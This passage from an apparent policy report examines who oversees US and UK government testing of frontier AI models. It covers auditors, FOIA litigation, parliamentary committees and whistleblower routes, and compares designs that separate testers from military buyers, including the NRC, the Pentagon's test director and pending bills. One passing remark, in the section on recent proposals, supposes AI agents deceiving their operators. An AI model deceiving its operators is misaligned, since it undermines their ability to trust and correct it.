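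### Auditors and inspectors general

GAO, which audits the executive for Congress, could in principle follow a model through all three departments. It has staff with security clearances and can sue for records, except those about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. That exception could matter far more at the NSA than at CAISI.

GAO doesn't appear to have published a review of this testing. In September 2025 it counted 94 government-wide requirements on AI, but it didn't study how well agencies test models. Another GAO report set out a framework for comparing countries' competitiveness in AI. Any committee could ask GAO to review the tests. Without second-guessing the science, auditors could check whether testers set their thresholds before seeing the scores, kept logs of their effort and sent bad results to the people who approve purchases.

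Inspectors general work inside departments and agencies but report to Congress as well as to the head of their own organization. The NSA, the Pentagon, and the Departments of Energy and Commerce each have one. They can read more than almost any outsider, and the Pentagon's would be well placed to find out what happened to the warnings about Grok. But each covers only one department or agency, so several would have to work together to review a joint test. As far as is known, none has published a review of frontier model testing.

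Inspectors general have limited independence. The Secretary of War can stop some inquiries by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, but must tell Congress why. In January 2025, Trump removed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled that the removals were unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

### A request for seven pages

Anyone can ask a US agency for records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and a court can order the agency to release them. On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, asked four agencies for the White House's framework for reviewing models before release, and for records on its legal basis and the companies involved. It had received nothing by 1 September, when it sued.

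Protect Democracy had a fairly strong argument. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), it said the framework appeared to be unclassified, because Trump's order called for classifying only the benchmarking and officials had already shown the framework to private companies. The group also warned that winning later would be of little use, because new models were going through the review under rules nobody could examine in time.

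The government produced 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, added that it had been revealed only "very partly". On 30 October came a refusal, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The agencies had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them:

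| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cyber information; internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order from May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security; the same cyber law; commercial confidentiality |

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This claim is more plausible for a hacking test than for seven pages that companies have already seen, though showing a document to a few companies in confidence isn't the same as publishing it. A judge could settle the question by reading them in private. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed.

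The list of withheld records includes messages that identify partners cleared for early access to a "covered model". The earliest is dated 25 June, so officials were apparently choosing who got such a model five weeks before they finished the rules.

Protect Democracy waited 12 weeks for the refusal, which is quick by current standards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the request backlog hit a record in the 2025 financial year, and that even simple requests to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days.

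A request for actual test results would probably be less successful. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold information about its activities, and the Atomic Energy Act protects the NNSA's nuclear secrets. CAISI could cite developers' commercial secrets. The Congressional Research Service noted that CAISI's original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency.

### Britain's committees and auditors

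The Commons science committee oversaw UK AISI while it was in the science ministry. In July 2026 the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which the public administration committee covers. Commons committees are usually organised by department, so the move could end oversight by the MPs who know the institute best, unless the two committees agree to share the work. Either committee can question the institute's directors in public, but neither has regular access to secret results.

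The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, made up of MPs and peers, can look across departments. This is useful because the subject involves the institute, the Ministry of Defence's scientists at Dstl and the cyber specialists at GCHQ. But the committee also lacks routine access to the most secret material.

The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has access to classified material. Its members, drawn from both houses of Parliament, are bound by the Official Secrets Act, and it can require information from MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The Justice and Security Act 2013 also lets it examine other government work on "intelligence or security matters", but only work listed in a memorandum that it agrees with the prime minister. The list has included Defence Intelligence and parts of the Cabinet Office. UK AISI isn't known to be on it.

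The ISC's remit therefore doesn't seem to cover the institute, although it covers some of the institute's partners. The committee could ask GCHQ what its National Cyber Security Centre contributed to a test, or how GCHQ uses the model. It would have no clear right to ask the institute for the result, or to ask Dstl what its scientists did. The prime minister and the committee could fix this without a new law by adding the institute to the list. The ISC has complained before that ministers gave security work to ordinary departments without extending the committee's remit to cover it.

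The prime minister can also remove passages from the ISC's reports and has some control over when they are published. The committee sent its report on Russia to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but it was not published until July 2020, after an election.

The National Audit Office can examine whether the institute spends its money well, and has a legal right to the documents it needs. It can't question the merits of government policy, so it could ask whether a test was well run but not whether the army should have bought the model. No audit of the institute's testing appears to have been published.

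British freedom of information law would be little help with joint tests. It completely exempts anything that GCHQ, including its National Cyber Security Centre, supplied or that relates to GCHQ, and officials needn't show that release would cause harm. A document from Dstl gets weaker protection, because officials relying on the exemptions for defence or national security must weigh the public interest in releasing it. So the choice of testing partner can affect what the public may later read about a test.

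### Courts, whistleblowers and allies

Judges can force the government to explain itself, but only when someone brings a case. In one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, a judge examined officials' motives for blacklisting the company, but neither suit depended on a secret test score. If a case did, the US government could claim the evidence was a state secret and try to keep it out of court. British judges can hear secret evidence in closed session, with a cleared lawyer representing the side that isn't allowed to see it.

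A tester with a clearance might be the only person who knows about a bad result and wants to report it. In the United States, intelligence staff can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees, but this doesn't always happen. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld it from Congress.

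The definition of an urgent concern may be a bigger obstacle, because it excludes differences of opinion on public policy. A tester would have a good case when reporting that a colleague had falsified a score, but might not when reporting that a general had read an accurate score and bought the model anyway.

British testers have less protection. The Official Secrets Act has no public interest defence, and the main whistleblowing law doesn't cover staff of the intelligence agencies. They can raise concerns internally, and the institute's own civil servants can complain to the Civil Service Commission if they think someone has broken the civil service code.

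Allied testers are probably the best check on whether a secret result is correct, because they have the expertise and sometimes access to the same model. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July. But a country that shares a secret normally decides who else may see it, so the British institute would normally need permission to publish a classified American finding. The White House can also ask developers to withhold new models from the British institute, as it did in September. And an ally may be just as keen to use the model for its own military.

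### Following one finding

Suppose government testers find that a fictional model, Heron, lets untrained volunteers plan a military operation almost as well as professional officers can. Officials classify the result. The armed forces then deploy Heron, and its developer keeps selling it to the public.

| Who | Would they know the armed forces use Heron? | Would they know the test result? |
|---|---|---|
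| US: testers, the Secretary of War, senior White House officials | Yes | Very likely |
| US: Armed Services committees | Probably, through budgets and briefings | Only if the Pentagon tells them |
| US: House Science and Senate Commerce | Perhaps from the news | Only if CAISI took part and tells them |
| US: GAO and inspectors general | If they look | If they look, or someone complains |
| UK: UK AISI, Dstl, the ministers responsible | Probably | Very likely |
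| UK: ISC | If an intelligence agency uses it | Perhaps, if GCHQ or Defence Intelligence has it |
| UK: other parliamentary committees | Perhaps from the news | Probably not |
| Heron's developer | Yes, if it supplies the model directly | Perhaps a summary |
| The public in both countries | Perhaps, from a contract announcement | Probably only from a leak |

Quite a few people in Congress and Parliament could learn that the armed forces use Heron, but far fewer would learn that testers had found it dangerous. An overseer who knew only about the purchase would have no particular reason to ask for the test result.

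In the United States, Congress would be most likely to learn of the finding if the NSA had made it and treated the test as an intelligence activity. If CAISI's taskforce had made it, the Pentagon, the NSA and the Energy Department might all know, and each might leave it to another department to tell Congress. In Britain, Dstl's scientists could help produce the result and the Ministry of Defence could deploy the model without the ISC having a clear right to information about either.

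A legislator who learned of the result could question ministers or officials in private, threaten to cut a budget or ask for an audit. It would be much harder to warn the people who might face a militia equipped with Heron. An American committee would have to vote to disclose the result and perhaps defy the president, and the ISC would have to get its warning past the prime minister.

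## Which institutional designs keep testers apart from military buyers?

Governments have tried several ways of protecting testers from interested parties, each with partial success. In 1974 Congress took responsibility for reactor safety away from the agency that made nuclear weapons, and in 1983 it created an independent test office inside the Pentagon. From 2010 a British centre examined equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, under an arrangement with GCHQ. The AI bills in Congress mostly aim to make testers independent of AI companies. They do much less to separate testers from the armed forces, and two would put the testing inside departments that use models for defence.

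### Six criteria

A tester that can stand up to a military buyer needs:

- Separate command: nobody between the chief tester and the president or prime minister buys or uses models for defence.
- A separate budget: the buyer can't cut the tester's money or staff.
- Protected leadership: the chief tester has a fixed term and can lose the job only for a serious, stated reason.
- Access to secrets: the testers have clearances, secure computers and a right to the models and documents they need.
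- A duty to report outside the executive: the law requires the tester to send findings to the legislature on a schedule, and the buyer can't edit them first.
- Power over what happens next: a bad result delays a purchase or release, or at least forces someone to answer it.

CAISI's recent history shows that putting testers under a separate command from military buyers isn't enough to keep them independent. The centre is outside the Pentagon, but it still lost a director after four days and reportedly had to stop publishing reports.

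The criteria can also conflict. A tester that avoided all contact with military bodies would know too little to judge a model's nuclear answers. It could borrow specialists from those bodies, but it would need a right to their help, because a buyer who disliked the tester's questions could claim that the specialists were unavailable.

Separating testers from military buyers may also make the testers too strict, because a tester with no use for a model loses little by delaying a good one. Nuclear companies have made this complaint about their regulator for decades.

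### The agency that made bombs and licensed reactors

The Atomic Energy Commission made America's nuclear weapons. From 1954 its five commissioners also promoted civilian nuclear power and decided whether each reactor was safe enough to license. In 1961 they gave the regulatory staff their own director, but the staff still relied on the commission's development side for safety research.

This became a problem in the early 1970s, when some of the commission's experts began to doubt the emergency cooling systems meant to stop a reactor from melting. In small-scale tests in Idaho, most of the emergency water escaped before it reached the model reactor's core. The regulators wanted more research, but the division that developed reactors controlled the money for it, and its priority was a new type of reactor.

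Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. In January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, with its own research office, and a new development agency took over weapons work and most of the research. The NRC's five commissioners serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. By law, the president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The NRC must report serious incidents to Congress, and it can close a reactor. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

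The split ended the direct conflict between promoting reactors and judging them, but the regulators still felt pressure from industry. In 2001 the NRC wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC agreed to wait until February. Inspectors then found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare the company money.

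A fixed term protects a tester only if the president respects it or a court enforces it. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause, despite the legal protection commissioners have.

For AI testing, the most important part of the split is that Congress did not separate the regulator from the promoter where the customer was the military. The NRC regulated civilian reactors, but the weapons plants stayed with the development agency. In 1977 they passed to the Energy Department, which largely policed its own nuclear safety. In 1989 federal agents raided Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for bombs, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

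Congress partly filled that gap in 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body with up to five members. The board can make recommendations, which the Energy Secretary must accept or reject, normally in public, but it can't order the Energy Department to act. It has no role in the safety of the weapons themselves, though it may see secret information about them when its work requires it. In 2018 the department restricted the board's access to staff and information, and Congress responded by strengthening the board's rights in law.

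A duty to respond could work well for AI tests. If a civilian tester recommended that the Pentagon stop using a model until its developer had fixed a fault, the Secretary of War would have to accept or reject the recommendation in writing. The details could stay secret, but Congress would know there was an issue to ask about.

### A test office inside the Pentagon

In 1983 Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) because members suspected that the armed services were too easy on their own weapons. The services still run most of the tests, but the director approves the test plans for major programmes, watches the tests and writes a separate assessment of whether the weapon works in realistic conditions.

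The office is part of the Pentagon, which is the customer, but Congress gave it unusual protection. The director is a civilian whom the Senate must confirm. The president can dismiss the director but must tell Congress why. The annual report goes to Congress and the Secretary of War at the same time, so the secretary can't withhold a bad one. The office has its own line in the defence budget, and its position inside the Pentagon lets its staff see almost everything they need.

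The new office soon had some effect. In 1985 the Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, after the office assessed its disappointing operational tests. The office's director later also began overseeing the live-fire tests that Congress required after the Army's dispute over the Bradley fighting vehicle.

The director's main power is over timing, because a major weapon can't go into full production until the director has reported on its operational tests. But the Pentagon can buy many weapons before then. The F-35 fighter didn't get approval for full production until March 2024, after long delays to the final tests, and by then its manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft. The director's office had been reporting the aircraft's faults to Congress for years, but the purchases continued.

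Public reporting has also weakened. For the 2021 financial year, the office began producing two versions of its annual report, a fuller one for Congress and a public one that leaves out some details. So a tester can meet a duty to report to the legislature while telling the public less.

In late May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant functions, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The press reported that the office had just decided to oversee tests of Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but the cuts show a weakness in the design. The law requires "sufficient" staff without giving a number, so the head of the department that buys the weapons could halve the staff of the office that judges them. The director's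 duties and right to report to Congress formally stayed the same.

DOT&E would also need changes before it could be much of a check on frontier AI. The rule on full production automatically covers only programmes much larger than the $200 million awards to AI developers, though the director can add others. The office assesses whether a weapon works for American forces, and nobody has asked it to test whether the same product would help a member of the public make a nerve agent.

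### Huawei's centre in Banbury

British telephone companies bought a lot of equipment from Huawei, and the government worried that China could use it for spying or sabotage. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, where staff with British security clearances looked for flaws in its products. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and wanted GCHQ to run the centre. The government left the staff on Huawei's payroll, but gave GCHQ a leading role in senior appointments and set up an oversight board in 2014. A GCHQ official chaired the board, and its members came from government, the telephone companies and Huawei. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters.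 The board reported to the prime minister's national security adviser and published its reports.

In its 2018 report, the board said it could give only limited assurance that Huawei's equipment posed no risk to national security. The next report found serious faults in the way Huawei wrote software. One product contained 70 full copies of a common security component, in four different versions, some with known flaws, and each copy had to be fixed separately. The British testers blamed poor engineering and didn't think the Chinese state had planted the faults.

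For years, the centre also couldn't be sure that the software it examined was the same software that telephone networks were using. Its staff read Huawei's source code, the human-readable version of a program, but the networks run a machine-readable version built from it. The staff couldn't reliably reproduce that version from the code they had inspected. An AI tester who examines an early version of a model has a similar difficulty, since the developer may retrain it or change its safeguards before release.

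The board's reports show that a government can describe the results of sensitive tests in some detail without publishing a guide for attackers. The reports had less effect on Huawei's conduct. The board complained repeatedly that the company had made too little progress, but it could not fine Huawei or stop a sale. When the government banned new Huawei equipment from 5G networks in July 2020, its main stated reason was new American sanctions, which would force Huawei to use unfamiliar components that British testers might not be able to vouch for. The board's July 2021 report appears to have been its last.

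The centre is only a partial model for separating testers from military buyers. The government's published arrangements were mainly meant to keep it independent of Huawei, the developer. But GCHQ also breaks into foreign networks, many of which used Huawei equipment, so a flaw that worried the centre's staff could have been valuable to GCHQ. Nobody has shown that GCHQ used the centre's findings this way.

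### Putting CAISI into law

None of the American proposals for restructuring AI testing had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The AI Security and Innovation Act has made the most progress. It would give CAISI a basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Members introduced it on 18 June and the House Science Committee approved it a week later, according to FYI's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the vote was unanimous. The full House does not appear to have voted on it. In the Senate, Todd Young and Maria Cantwell have sponsored a separate bill to put the centre into law.

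A basis in law would make the centre harder to abolish, but the bill would give its director little protection. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), prepared for the June vote, has the Commerce Secretary appoint the director and provides no fixed term or protection from dismissal. What happened to Collin Burns could therefore happen again after the bill passed. The centre would also expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

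The director would have to consult the Secretary of Defense, the Energy Secretary and the intelligence agencies, which is sensible for a tester that needs their expertise. A change to the definitions is more worrying. Under the 16 June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), Commerce would define which systems the centre covers. By 22 June, the text required Commerce to coordinate the definition with the Director of National Intelligence, among others. An intelligence official would thus help decide which systems the civilian testers examine. Commerce would still have to publish the definition, whereas the NSA has not published its threshold for hacking.

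Publishing results would be optional. Companies' information would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the centre could release it only with the company's consent. A developer might argue that these protections cover a test score for its unreleased model. The Commerce Secretary, not the director, would write a yearly report to Congress on matters such as new capabilities that affect national security.

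Under the bill, the director could send assessments to the National Security Council without going through Commerce. This might have helped in June 2026, when CAISI seems to have had little influence over the decision on Anthropic's models. But the council includes the Secretary of War, whose department is the largest customer, so the military would also receive the findings. The bill gives the director no regulatory or enforcement power.

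The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre, twice its regular funding from Congress. That is only about a third more than the centre has this year including its loan, and about a quarter of UK AISI's budget. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment until members had a better idea of the cost. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 on experts the centre could hire at special pay rates. With more money, the centre could borrow fewer specialists from military bodies.

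### Where should the centre live?

The bill would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study moving the centre from NIST to another part of the department. Transformer reported that some House members had considered moving it to the Energy, War or State departments instead, partly because Commerce's mission to promote growth could conflict with safety.

Commerce does have a commercial conflict of interest, but moving the centre to Energy or War would replace it with a military one. The Energy Department has supercomputers, cleared scientists and secure laboratories, but it also makes nuclear weapons. In the War Department, the centre's head would answer to the official who wants soldiers to have new models within 30 days of release. State would be a better choice in this respect because it has no weapons programme, but it isn't known for testing software and would probably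 have to borrow even more specialists than Commerce does. An independent commission like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would avoid all three departments, but none of these proposals would create one.

### Auditors whom the developers pay

The Great American AI Act relies on private auditors instead. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published it for comment on 4 June 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Large frontier developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization", an auditor licensed by CAISI, to check whether they were controlling catastrophic risks. The draft would also have moved CAISI out of NIST and authorised $100 million for it. In an FAQ, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator.

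The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws, and Transformer reported that this left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress. In July the sponsors introduced its section on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on keeping models contained. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and there is no sign that it has advanced since.

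The new bill gives auditors' findings more force than the draft, under which, Transformer noted, developers could have ignored their auditors' recommendations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with a right to challenge it in court. Congress would receive every order.

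Federal bodies could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. If the NSA has been slowing down unreleased models for that reason, as one press account suggests, it would have to persuade the Commerce Secretary and let the developer contest the evidence. This would separate a body that uses models from the official who restricts them. Agencies could still restrict a model on other grounds, such as export control.

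The bill does less to keep the auditors away from military customers. Developers would choose and pay the auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on the auditors' independence from the AI industry, but the bill's summary mentions no similar check on their ties to the Pentagon. A consultancy could audit a developer's model while advising the armed forces on how to use it.

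The bill excludes "lawful federal activity" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Some exemption is necessary because the definition covers incidents with 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, which a lawful military operation could easily cause. But the exemption would give auditors little reason to examine how the armed forces use a model. They could still examine what the public could do with the same abilities.

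The official in charge of licensing would also have weak protection. The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the department's other under secretaries need the president's nomination and the Senate's approval, and that the bill doesn't mention CAISI. Two bills by the same congressman could therefore leave Commerce with a testing centre and a separate licensing office, but no clear rule on how they share findings.

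Other recent proposals also treat independence mainly as independence from companies. In September, a coalition letter posted by ARI (2026) urged senators to make audits mandatory and have the government set the standards instead of the companies. Cantwell's October framework combined government and third-party testing. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers could check whether AI agents deceive their operators. This division of work is practical, but it would leave the government's security experts testing the subjects where a military customer's interests matter most. The framework isn't a bill, and neither is the bipartisan plan in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline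 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from 19 November.

### Compulsory tests in a weapons department

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department do the testing. Anyone developing a model above a certain size would have to take part and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. A company that refused couldn't release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

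The bill would solve the problem of access, which both CAISI and UK AISI face. It would also give copies of the most capable models to the department that designs nuclear weapons. The bill doesn't keep the programme apart from the NNSA, limit what officials may do with a model after testing it, or say which part of the department would run the tests. It would require the department to look for "weaponization" by foreign adversaries and terrorists, but not for risks from the government's own use.

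The bill's power over releases is also limited. A company must take part in the programme before it can release a model, but the model doesn't have to pass any test, so a developer that cooperates fully could release it even after a terrible report. Congress would get a plan for permanent oversight within a year, with a summary of test results, and yearly updates after that. Outsiders would carry out independent assessments only "to the extent feasible".

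The design would be much safer with additions such as a separate office with its own budget and a ban on using submitted models for weapons work. But the bill has made little progress. The last action listed in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is the bill's referral to a Senate committee in September 2025.

A newer House bill, the American AI Security Act, would move in the same direction. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 18 September, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Developers would have to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, so it could test whether the models help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This would make the NSA's voluntary role compulsory and extend it to fields outside the agency's main expertise. The bill doesn't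 appear to have had a vote.

### Research centres that live on defence money

The Federation of American Scientists' plan, published in October, would keep the NSA's role but have outsiders check its work. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the plan, proposed that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the standards for testing frontier models. These centres are non-profit or university-run laboratories that work for government sponsors under long contracts. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compared this with FedRAMP, the programme in which independent assessors check cloud services before federal agencies use them.

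These centres already have secure buildings and cleared technical staff, so they could start testing sooner than a new agency. Their contracts also restrict outside work. The Federation of American Scientists argued that the centres therefore don't depend on AI developers for money and have no stake in whether a model is judged dangerous.

Liu named four candidates, all of which depend on the Pentagon through their defence sponsors: a MITRE centre for national security engineering, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Center for Communications and Computing has long worked mainly for the NSA, so it would be reviewing the standards of the agency that pays for it. A laboratory in that position might well catch technical mistakes, which its sponsor would want to know about,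 but it would find it harder to report that the sponsor had set a threshold to suit itself.

A civilian sponsor would help separate the assessors from military buyers. NIST already sponsors a cyber security research centre that MITRE runs, so a civilian agency could pay for the assessments and receive the reports, though MITRE would still earn much of its income from defence. The assessors could also send their reports to Congress, as the Pentagon's test director does. The plan is a think tank's recommendation, and no agency appears to have adopted it.

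An earlier memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, proposed that the Pentagon's own AI office lead the benchmarking of military models and that a unit of that office attack the models to find their weaknesses. This is much easier to defend, because the memo is about whether a model works for the military, and a buyer should check that before spending money. The arrangement becomes a problem when the same office's results also have to reassure the public.

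### How the designs compare

The table shows only how well each design separates testers from military buyers, so a design marked "yes" can still have a conflict of interest involving the developer. The NRC's entry covers only civilian reactors. The table lists the FRONTIER Act in place of the Great American AI Act, whose section on frontier models it replaced.

Adding up the entries would be misleading, because one weak point can make the whole design ineffective. Suppose a design has a 90% chance of finding a danger, a 90% chance of reporting it to someone who can act, and a 90% chance that this person acts. It then works about 73% of the time. If the chance of action falls to 10%, the design works only about 8% of the time, even though testing and reporting are as good as before.

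| Design | Separate command | Separate budget | Protected leadership | Access to secrets | Duty to report outside the executive | Power over what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Yes: own commission | Yes: own funds, mostly from industry fees | Partly: the law requires a cause, but Trump gave none | Yes: cleared staff | Yes: serious incidents go to Congress | Yes: can close a reactor |
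| Pentagon test director | No: answers to the Secretary of War | Partly: own budget line, but the secretary halved the staff | Partly: the president must give Congress reasons for a dismissal | Yes: works inside the Pentagon | Yes: annual report to Congress | Partly: must report before full production |
| Huawei centre | Partly: outside the Ministry of Defence, but GCHQ chaired the board | Yes: Huawei paid | No: nothing in law | Yes: cleared staff | Partly: published reports, but no law required them | No: advice only |
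| AI Security and Innovation Act | Partly: Commerce runs it, but the intelligence director helps define what it covers | Yes: $20 million a year through Commerce | No: Commerce Secretary appoints, with no fixed term | Partly: may run classified tests, but needs partners' knowledge | Partly: yearly report by the secretary; publishing results is optional | No: no enforcement power |
| FRONTIER Act | Partly: Commerce licenses private auditors, who may also work for the Pentagon | Yes: developers pay | No: Commerce Secretary appoints the licensing official | Partly: full access to company material, but no stated access to government secrets | Partly: Congress sees emergency orders; the public sees redacted audits | Yes: Commerce can suspend a model |
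| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | No: the Energy Secretary also oversees nuclear weapons | No: no separate funding | No: no separate director | Yes: classified testing and access to the models | Partly: yearly plan with a summary of results | Partly: can block companies that refuse tests, but not models that do badly |
| Research centres as assessors | No: the Pentagon appoints them | No: defence sponsors pay | No: no protection proposed | Yes: cleared staff and secure buildings | No: none proposed | No: federal agencies make the final decision |
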